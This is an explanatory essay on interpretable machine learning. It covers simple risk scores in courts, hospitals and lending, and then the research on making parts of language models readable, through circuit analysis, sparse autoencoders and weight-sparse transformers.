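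On the real datasets, the EBM and the boosted trees are practically tied. RuleFit scores about 0.009 lower than LightGBM, so it ranks a negative case above a positive one in about nine more of every 1,000 pairs. That difference might be trivial for choosing whom to send an advertisement, but a hospital that screens many thousands of people would want to know what the extra errors were. These figures are averages, so the loss on a particular dataset may be larger, or there may be none.

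The statistical tests don't establish that the compact models are as good. LightGBM beat IAIML-A on 26 datasets and lost on 13. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Krishnamoorthy found no significant difference between the two, but IAIML-A could still be slightly worse. The EBM's advantage over IAIML-A was significant.

Krishnamoorthy's method beat every rival on datasets where pairs of variables carried most of the information and single variables carried little. It did worse where the outcome depended on three or more variables at once. A compact model can therefore outperform a black box if its designer has guessed the right structure.

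Krishnamoorthy designed two of the six models, so independent tests would be useful. In a similar case, the creators of IGANN, another additive model, reported that it could outperform EBMs. A later comparison found that the EBM was often better, and attributed the difference to the original study not allowing the EBM to use any pairs of variables.

### Interpretable models that nobody can simulate

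That later comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from a public collection. Of these, 137 required a number as the answer (regression) and 79 required a yes or no (classification). The paper tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification, which it counts as 16, although four appear in both groups. The tests took more than 700,000 training runs in all.

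They labelled each method with one of Lipton's three levels of transparency. Of the 12 methods, they called seven decomposable, including EBMs, two algorithmically transparent, and only three simulatable. The simulatable ones were ordinary decision trees, optimized sparse decision trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. An interpretable model reported to match a black box may therefore be decomposable but not simulatable.

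For a single prediction, the difference can be reversed. If an EBM uses 20 variables and ten pairs, a person with its tables looks up 30 values and makes 29 additions, or about 60 steps, even if the tables contain thousands of entries. Using a model with 130 weighted patterns may mean checking all 130 and adding up the weights of those that apply. The checks alone would exceed Slack and colleagues' rough limit of 100 operations. Like Lipton's tree with a million endpoints, the EBM is easier to use for one prediction than to read in full.

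Krishnamoorthy's component count is a rough guide to a different task, auditing the entire model. Some components are also harder to read than others. Krishnamoorthy estimates that a typical RuleFit rule combines three or four conditions, while an IAIML pattern has at most two, so two models with 130 components each may not take equally long to read.

Billa and colleagues found a clear ranking in regression, with EBMs highest, then a group that included symbolic regression, and linear models and decision trees in the lowest group. This partly supports Rudin's explanation of Breiman's dilemma, because someone who compared only linear models and trees with more flexible methods would have seen a loss of accuracy. It also suggests that replacing a decomposable model with a small tree can reduce accuracy.

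Symbolic regression did better than the trees, and Billa and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores and those of EBMs in a direct comparison. But it fell behind as datasets grew. Longer searches didn't help, and the formulas stayed very small, so the researchers suspect that the method's strong bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. If so, the limit on size reduced accuracy in datasets large enough to reveal those patterns, as one would expect from the noise argument.

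In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods' scores overlapped too much to rank them clearly. This overlap is consistent with a large Rashomon set, though Billa and colleagues didn't measure one.

Their results for trees fit Rudin's reply to Breiman less well. The optimized trees were much smaller than the trees that a traditional method built one question at a time, but they were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less so. The traditional trees could be up to six questions deep, so they had at most 64 endpoints. The optimized trees took about 100 times as long to train, and the study limited training time. On this evidence, optimization makes a tree easier to read but doesn't raise the B that Breiman gave trees for prediction.

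Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other, not with black boxes, so their study can't show how much accuracy people lose by choosing an interpretable method. They cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and co-authors, which focused on GAMs, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they note that decision trees ranked oddly low on its interpretability criteria. A finding of no trade-off for GAMs would in any case concern decomposable models.

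Neither benchmark compares very small models with black boxes. Krishnamoorthy's includes black boxes but no model as small as the seven-endpoint tree for the FICO data, while the one by Billa and colleagues includes small trees but no black boxes. Together they are good evidence that decomposable models for tabular data lose little or no accuracy. The loss from using a model that fits on an index card is much less certain, and so far the evidence that it is small comes more from individual examples.

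### A new kind of black box for tables

Most of these comparisons treat boosted trees as the strongest black boxes for tables, which may be out of date because of tabular foundation models. These are large networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. For a new task, the user gives the model the training records and the cases to predict, and it can produce answers without any change to its weights.

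Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), who built a software library called TabTune for these models, say the models challenge the long-held belief that tree-based methods are best for tables. According to their review, TabPFN, one of the earliest, gives competitive accuracy on tables of up to about 10,000 records, and the later TabICL can handle half a million. They also mention early results in which such models gave more reliable probabilities than older methods, especially when data were scarce. These judgements come from people who develop tools for the models, and calling TabPFN's accuracy "competitive" is a weaker claim than calling it better.

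If these models turn out to be consistently more accurate than boosted trees, the benchmarks above understate how much accuracy a simple model loses, because neither benchmark includes them. They would also be much harder to replace with a readable description, because each prediction depends on both the network's weights and every record the user supplied. Even someone who understood the weights would have to consider the whole table.

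Rudin's theory predicts that any gain from tabular foundation models will be small where outcomes are noisy. But some improvement is possible on small datasets. Many models may fit a few hundred records equally well and still differ on new cases, and a network trained on many other tables might be better at choosing among them. What helps it choose may be simple, and if so, a simple model trained to copy its predictions could also become more accurate. To test this, researchers would need to compare tabular foundation models with points scores and small trees, including trees distilled from those models, on the same noisy datasets.

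## Simple models in courts, hospitals and lending

Courts, hospitals and lenders mostly work with tables of facts about noisy events, a kind of data that suits simple models. They also used simple scores long before machine learning. Rudin mentions a 1928 score in which Ernest Burgess gave prisoners points to predict who would violate parole. Being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" added to a prisoner's predicted risk. Today an algorithm can choose the questions and the points from data. Some of the resulting models perform as well as black boxes on past records, but fewer have come into use, and showing that they improve decisions is even harder.

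### Three rules and a secret questionnaire

The best-known example predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face arrest again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
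4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Suppose a defendant is a 23-year-old woman with two prior offences. Rule 1 doesn't apply to her but rule 2 does, so the model predicts an arrest. Her lawyer can see at once that the prediction would change to "no arrest" if one of the offences turned out to belong to someone else with the same name, or when she turned 24.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, the algorithm that found these rules. CORELS starts with about 122 conditions, such as "more than three priors", and searches for the ordered list that minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. The researchers set the penalty at 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct the predictions for at least 0.5% of the 6,217 defendants in the training data, or about 31 people.

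With 122 conditions, there are 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and 25 billion of five. CORELS avoids checking most of them. Suppose it has already found a complete list with a total of 0.35 and is now checking lists that begin with a different rule. If that rule's mistakes plus the penalty already exceed 0.35, later rules can't lower the total, so CORELS discards every list that begins with it. When no lists remain, it has proved that its best one is the best possible on the training data. According to Rudin, this took less than a minute for the Florida records.

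Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS, the secret risk score from Northpointe (now called Equivant). They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest.

| | CORELS | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information collected | Age, sex, number of prior offences | Up to 137 questionnaire items |
| Average accuracy on test cases | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Who can see the formula | Anyone | The company and, it says, the agencies that use it |

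The CORELS figure is an average over ten nearly identical lists, each learned from nine tenths of the records and tested on the rest. Accuracy varied by much more than half a point between test samples, so the result is a tie. Random forests and several other standard methods did no better. About 46% of these defendants faced a new charge within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time, and none of the methods did very well compared with that.

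The tie with random forests is better evidence for simple models in general than the tie with COMPAS, because COMPAS may not be very complicated. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if Northpointe published it. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe was then trying to make the formula public under a patent.

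### What the rules reveal about age and sex

Rule 1 predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record, but not for his twin sister, who also has no record. Many people would object to this, and they can because the rule is readable. But reading it doesn't tell them whether a court should count sex. One person may argue that young men do reoffend more often, and another that a defendant shouldn't face a worse prediction for a trait he didn't choose.

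A readable model makes it easy to check what the disputed variable, sex, contributes. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it produced a shorter list, which predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. A court could therefore leave out sex with little loss of average accuracy, but doing so would change the prediction for every man aged 18 to 20 with no more than one prior offence.

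Leaving race out of the CORELS rules did not remove the racial gap in errors. Like COMPAS, the rules wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because Black defendants in the Broward records were younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6). That would explain the gap but wouldn't justify it, especially if the police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour.

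Nobody has shown that these rules improve court decisions, and their creators don't propose that courts adopt them. Angelino and colleagues warn that the rules can't be used to make policy because they are not causal and don't account for how harmful different mistakes are. Rudin and colleagues also say they don't favour basing any such decision on age and criminal history alone. They use the rules to argue that a court doesn't need a secret model to get this accuracy.

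### How typing errors add up

The earlier figure of 73% for long forms with at least one typing error assumes that each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that every entry is correct is then 0.99^130, or about 27%. The CORELS rules need only three facts, so about 3% of forms would contain an error.

The 73% overstates the problem for any one COMPAS score, because no score uses every answer. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the score for violent crime depends on at most 26 of the 137 items. With 26 items, about 23% of forms would contain an error that could affect that score, and many of those errors would be too small to matter.

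A short model gives clerks fewer chances to make a mistake, but each mistake can affect the prediction more. If a clerk enters four prior offences instead of three for a 40-year-old, the CORELS prediction changes from "no arrest" to "arrest". The same mistake might barely change a score that adds up dozens of items. The stronger argument for a short model is that the defendant can find the mistake. As an example of what can happen without a short model, Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score.

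People can miscalculate even a transparent score with few inputs. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in which such an error contributed to the release of a dangerous man, who committed murder while on bail.

### A simple score that courts use

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple score that many US courts use when deciding what should happen to someone before trial. It predicts whether the person will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the initiative that helps courts adopt the score, lists its nine factors, which include age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. Unlike the CORELS rules, the PSA doesn't use sex as a factor.

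The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013 from records of 1.5 million cases. Researchers could use only about half of the records. The rest were incomplete or concerned people who had stayed in jail, and nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have turned up to court if released.

Each factor adds points for one or more of the three outcomes. The points for missed court dates and new arrests are then converted to scales from 1 to 6, and the points for violence are converted to a warning flag. A person could do all this by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) strictly prohibits it and requires courts to use software to avoid human error. Simulatability is still useful here because courts must also show the result for every factor on each report, so a judge or defence lawyer can check the software's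 work.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research cites studies in four states that found Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores to be valid predictors. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* tested the PSA in Volusia County, Florida, and found that it predicted missed court dates and new arrests "fairly well" but left much of the variation unexplained.

A valid prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision, so researchers ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases and not in others. Assignment was based on case numbers, which court staff gave out as cases arrived, so it was essentially random (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Judges also had a police officer's account of the incident and could ignore the PSA's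 recommendation.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. In each, the judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signed promise to return.

| | PSA hidden from judge | PSA shown to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
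| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judges agreed with the PSA somewhat more often when they could see it, but they required cash bail about as often as before. To find out whether their decisions were better, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime, or released someone who would have done neither. But nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

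Random assignment partly solves this problem because the share of people who would behave well if released without bail should be about the same in both groups. If judges release more of these people in one group, they must be requiring cash bail from fewer of them. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate.

The study found no significant improvement from showing judges the PSA. Following its recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail unnecessarily from more people. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

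The trial doesn't show whether the scores are at fault. A local formula combines them with other considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to produce the recommendation. The scores could rank people well while the formula is too strict. The trial also covered only one county and compared a simple score with no score, not with a black box. Still, it found no clear benefit, and it is stronger evidence than any accuracy figure about what happens when a court adopts a readable model.

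### A points score for seizures

Doctors already use hundreds of points scores, most of which other doctors designed by hand. The 2HELPS2B score, which Rudin helped develop, has the same form, but a machine learning algorithm produced it. It estimates the risk that a critically ill patient will have a seizure, which can damage the brain. Doctors detect many seizures with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Rudin puts the cost of 24 hours of monitoring at $1,600 to $4,000, so hospitals want to know which patients need it for longest.

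| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern that repeats faster than twice a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (sharp waves associated with epilepsy) | 1 |
| Any of three named periodic or rhythmic patterns | 1 |
| A pattern with fast or sharp activity on top of it | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total corresponds to a risk:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
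|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A patient with an earlier seizure, epileptiform discharges and one of the three named patterns scores 3, which means a 50% risk of a seizure. In Rudin's example, doctors respond to this score with more than 72 hours of monitoring and preventive medication. The risks follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

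The algorithm, RiskSLIM, chooses both the findings and their points. It looks for the whole numbers that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × (number of findings that get points)

Here *n* is the number of patients in the training data, and sᵢ is patient *i*'s total, including this score's constant of −3. The label yᵢ is 1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 otherwise. The first part penalizes confident mistakes. A patient who had a seizure adds 0.13 to the sum if the total is 2, but 2.13 if it is −2. The second part keeps the score short.

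An easier method would be to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but this can lose a lot of information. If three findings each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, although a patient with all of them should get 1.2 more than a patient with none. RiskSLIM therefore searches among whole numbers from the start. If each finding can have from −10 to 10 points, there are nearly 86 million ways to score six findings, so it needs a shortcut:

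1. It replaces the curved error function with flat surfaces that lie on or below it, which are easier to minimise.
2. It finds the lowest point, at first allowing fractions.
3. If a finding gets 1.4 points, say, it splits the problem in two, with at most 1 point in one half and at least 2 in the other.
4. When all the points are whole numbers, it calculates the true error there and adds another flat surface that touches the curve at that place.
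5. It stops when no remaining option can beat the best score it has found.

Rudin reports that 2HELPS2B is as accurate as black box models and that researchers validated it on 2,111 patients from several hospitals. By 2020, hospitals in Wisconsin and Massachusetts had adopted it. She also reports that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6%, and that the hospitals monitored 2.82 times as many patients and saved an estimated $6.1 million in the 2018 financial year.

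This is the best example in this section of a simple machine-learned model in practical use. But the estimated savings come from the score's own developers, and shorter monitoring helps patients only if doctors don't miss more seizures as a result. A comparison of brain damage or deaths with and without the score would be better evidence that patients benefit. The points take a few seconds to add up, but someone trained to read an EEG must first recognise patterns such as "brief rhythmic discharges", so most of the difficult work happens before anyone uses the model.

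### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

People can also use an interpretable model to find problems in the data. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and his colleagues gave the best-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained a generalized additive model (GAM), with extra terms for some pairs of variables, on records of 14,199 people with pneumonia. The model predicted who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat others at home.

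The model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals treated asthma patients as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from them.

In the 1990s, Caruana worked on a neural network trained on the same data. It was the most accurate model available, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. A separate set of rules had revealed the asthma pattern, and they feared the network had learned it too, along with other patterns nobody had noticed. With the GAM, a doctor can look at the curve or value for each variable and correct it. The GAM had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy on these records.

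Testing the model on past records could not have caught this error. Asthma patients in the test data had also received extra care, so a model that rated them low risk would have scored better than a corrected one. A trial that changed patients' treatment might have revealed the problem, but only by endangering some of them. The case is therefore stronger evidence for interpretability than one where ordinary testing would also have found the fault.

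The asthma example has limits as evidence, however. Doctors noticed the effect because it contradicted what they already knew. They might have accepted an equally misleading pattern that sounded plausible. The study also used past data and didn't test whether doctors made better decisions with the corrected model.

### A contest that expected black boxes

In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. The organisers assumed the task needed a black box. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

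Rudin and colleagues later compared several methods on the contest data:

| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% |
| One decision tree with seven endpoints | about 72% |

The results varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the ranking means little and the small tree effectively tied with the rest.

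A lender might still prefer another model. The tree sorts all applicants into seven groups and gives everyone in a group the same risk, which is too coarse for a lender that sets a different interest rate for each customer. The additive models don't have this problem. A large lender would also care about small differences in accuracy. With a million applications a year, one percentage point is 10,000 decisions, and a test with a margin of two points can't rule out a difference of that size.

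The data come from a group that Rudin and colleagues describe as especially hard to predict, with a high risk of default. They see the success of simple models on this dataset as a promising sign for other problems. One could also draw the opposite conclusion, because a simple model can more easily match a complex one when neither predicts very well. The results come from one set of past records, so they don't establish how using the tree would affect a lender's losses or its customers.

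### Legal duties to give reasons

US lenders have a legal reason to care whether they can explain a model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling the applicant that their score was too low isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes how a lender that uses a points score can identify its reasons for denying credit. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for other applicants, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history, where the average is 45, and 15 for length of credit history, where the average is 30. She also falls 5 points short on existing debt. The lender would list payment history first and length of credit history second.

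Giving the reasons for a credit denial is straightforward when the model adds up separate points. In a black box, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so the lender has to choose a method of dividing responsibility among them, and different methods can give different reasons. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on whether the Bureau keeps that guidance. A lender can meet it with a black box if it can identify the true reasons.

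US defendants may get less explanation than credit card applicants. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if the reports carried written warnings, including one that Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. Northpointe replies that the agencies using COMPAS can see the formula, but Rudin and colleagues point out that this doesn't help the person being scored.

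The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this right in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It suggested telling her how different personal data would have changed the result. A partial description of a model may therefore pass the legal test when a complete one fails because the applicant can't follow it.

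Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers many high-risk uses, including credit scoring, when the decision seriously affects someone, even if a person made the decision with the system's help. Like the US rule, it requires an explanation but not an interpretable model.

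This right may have little practical effect for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so rejected applicants may not be able to rely on it before those dates.

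Rudin's criticism of the European data protection rules applies to all of these laws to some extent. If a law requires an explanation but doesn't specify how faithful it must be, an organisation can satisfy the law with a plausible account that doesn't reflect how the model works.

### Why few organisations switch

A company can't easily charge for three rules that anyone can memorise. Rudin considers this the main obstacle to adopting simple models and thinks only a change in policy can remove it. A company that sells a secret score also doesn't suffer the consequences of its mistakes, and still gets paid if a typing error keeps someone in prison.

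The PSA shows one way around this. A philanthropic organisation paid for its development, and courts can use it under published terms. But the formula is only a small part of what a court needs. The PSA also comes with a scoring manual, training, a help desk and rules for checking quality, and somebody has to pay for all of these. An agency that already has a contract for COMPAS may find it easier to continue. COMPAS also collects information about what help a defendant might need, such as treatment for drug use, which the three CORELS rules can't provide. (Rudin and colleagues question whether all of that information is useful.)

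Building a good simple model also takes more effort than using a black box. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to construct a score by hand before RiskSLIM helped him. Most analysts learn to use black boxes, and standard software makes this easy. Some never look for an accurate interpretable model because they believe, as the organisers of the FICO contest did, that one can't exist.

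Companies also argue that people would manipulate a score if they knew how it worked. Rudin replies that if a score measures the right things, people can improve it only by becoming better risks, for example by paying their bills. This is true of only some factors. If a lender counts recent credit applications, someone could get a better score by no longer comparing loan offers, without becoming any more likely to repay. The companies' argument is weak for the CORELS rules, because defendants can't change their age or their past offences.

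### The case against simple scores

Most comparisons give the simple model and the black box the same table of facts. This tests the two models fairly, but a hospital or lender may face a different choice, because a neural network could use the EEG itself and a lender's model could use years of individual transactions. Reducing these to a few columns may discard the information that would have given the black box its advantage, as it would with a mammogram. The 2HELPS2B results don't rule this out unless the black boxes also had access to the full recording. In medicine, where a missed warning can kill a patient, this is a serious reason not to settle for a simple score too early.

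In criminal justice, more information has so far added little, so the objection to simple models is instead that a rule can be easy to read and still be a bad basis for holding someone in jail. The CORELS rules are wrong about a third of the time, and they treat every 19-year-old man the same, whatever he has done. They also predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. A short, open formula with a measured accuracy may make jailing people on this basis seem more scientific and respectable than it is. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) describes critics' concern that risk assessments could reproduce past discrimination while appearing neutral, and it favors using data to find out what helps people stay out of trouble.

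Rudin and colleagues reply that without a score, the decision returns to a judge, who is also a black box and may be more biased and less consistent. They would let judges adjust an open score for facts it leaves out, such as a defendant's job or treatment programme, but perhaps only to lower the estimated risk. In Dane County, though, judges made fewer errors than they would have by following the PSA's recommendations, and seeing the PSA did not measurably improve their decisions. A court therefore can't assume that a simple score will do better than its judges, and would need to run a similar trial of its own before adopting one.

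## How much of a language model has been put into readable form

Courts, hospitals and lenders can often use a simple model, but nobody has a points score that can write a letter or answer an open question. A readable language model would have to come from a neural network. Researchers can try to translate an existing network, as they did with the small one for modular addition, or train a new one that is easier to translate. So far they have described only parts of language models. Judging such a description requires knowing how much of the model it covers, how closely it matches the model, and how much work it took to produce.

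### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that findings about the insides of networks tend to cause excitement and then fail further tests. One of their examples is a 2021 paper on BERT, an early language model. Researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and found a convincing pattern. In a different dataset, the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences.

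*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether methods for studying circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out one task, work on a large model. It used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Earlier circuit studies had used far smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The study looked only at how Chinchilla outputs the letter of a multiple-choice answer once it has worked out which answer is right. A model from the same family with 7 billion weights couldn't do this. It picked the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, though it did a little better (32%) when scored on the text of the answers.

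A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its MLPs, which are blocks of neurons, process the information held at each token, and its attention heads fetch information from other tokens. Each token has a "key", and the token being processed has a "query". A head attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query and copies a "value" from them.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, and each adds to the score of every possible next token. Lieberum and colleagues averaged these contributions over 128 multiple-choice questions and found that 45 parts, fewer than 1% of the total, supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. When they copied the activity of those 45 parts from one question into a run on another, they recovered almost all of the model's performance on the first question.

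Some of the 45 were "correct letter" heads. For example, if the third option is right, earlier parts of the model pass that information to the head, which attends to the third label in the list and copies its letter. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce the head's queries, keys and values to three numbers each without hurting its performance. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the label's position in the list explained only part of what the heads did.

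The description therefore covers one step of one task, on six topics that the researchers chose because Chinchilla did well on them. It doesn't cover how the model computes the answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott say the work took months. The study is good evidence that researchers can find which parts of a large model matter for a task, but much weaker evidence that they can say what those parts do.

### Sparse autoencoders

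The parts of a language model are hard to describe partly because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activity at one point in the model, a list of numbers, and rewrites it as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It is trained to use few nonzero entries while still being able to rebuild the original list. Researchers hoped that each entry would stand for one concept that a person could name.

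In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether the autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with new "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. They compared a detector that used a few of the autoencoder's entries with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. The linear probe did better, although it does not give a readable description of that activity.

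Smith and colleagues had other reasons for the decision besides this test. Other groups had reported poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods gave similar results even on tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting misleading patterns in a dataset. Two of that paper's five authors also worked on the DeepMind test, so the findings are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also doubted that a model contains one set of "true concepts".

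Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed about what the test showed. He thought that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe. He also thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough versions of it should be useful already. He hoped for a way to correct a model when no available data separate its good reasoning from its bad reasoning. For example, his group had used sparse autoencoders to stop a classifier from relying on gender without needing examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks said this made him less confident that the method would work on harder cases.

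Marks conceded that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model probably had "a big update to make". The concession matters more here than his objection, because the replacement argument requires such an account.

Others remained optimistic, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in April 2025 predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. But *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described the DeepMind team's shift from reverse-engineering models to work that it can test on today's models and that serves specific safety goals. Neel Nanda changed his mind after trying hard to make the more ambitious reverse-engineering work. He had led the study of modular addition and worked on both the Chinchilla study and the autoencoder test.

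Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features an autoencoder learns. Researchers who still trace circuits may therefore not need autoencoders.

### Training a model with most of its weights at zero

A team at OpenAI tried to avoid the tangle instead of undoing it. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, nearly every neuron has a connection to everything in the next stage. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which each neuron has only a few connections, so that spreading a concept over many neurons becomes difficult. Their procedure has four steps:

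1. Train a sparse model. A small transformer learns to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each part of the model and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense model and raises the share of zeros gradually. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.
2. Choose a narrow task. The researchers wrote 20, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.
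3. Prune the model. An algorithm attaches an on-off switch to every neuron and every channel through which parts of the model exchange numbers. A part that is switched off stays at its average value whatever the input. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of parts that still does the task to a chosen standard, which is roughly a probability of 86% for the right token.
4. Count the connections among the remaining parts. This is the size of the circuit.

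Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code about equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Switching off only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the model does need those parts.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, a piece of text that starts with a single quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for double marks. Suppose the model has read `print('hello` and must now close the text. The circuit works like this:

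1. Two neurons in the first layer examine the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so here it is negative.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key. From the end of the text, it therefore looks back to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the other neuron to the current position. A negative value raises the score of the single mark, and the model outputs it.

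The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Anyone who has read these steps can predict what the model will do and what would happen if one of the neurons failed, so the model is simulatable on this task. The description isn't much use as a replacement for the model, because any programmer could already write a rule that copies the opening mark.

People learned something from a circuit for closing lists that they could not have guessed from the task. In Python a list starts with a square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end, so the model has to track how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a bracket detector over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough, instead of counting brackets. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but so does one bracket in ten tokens,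 so the method should fail when lists get long. The researchers tried long nested lists on the full model, and it closed them with too few brackets. They could also make it close a simple list with too many by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

This is a strong result because the circuit predicted errors that nobody had seen, and the predictions held in the full model, not just the pruned version. It also shows that a description can be valuable even if nobody would want to use it in place of the model.

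Gao and colleagues examined three circuits this closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Even these descriptions are incomplete. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model, and the other 32 presumably matter for other text. When the researchers checked the circuit's nodes on ordinary code, they found that only some kept exactly the same meaning.

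### What readability costs

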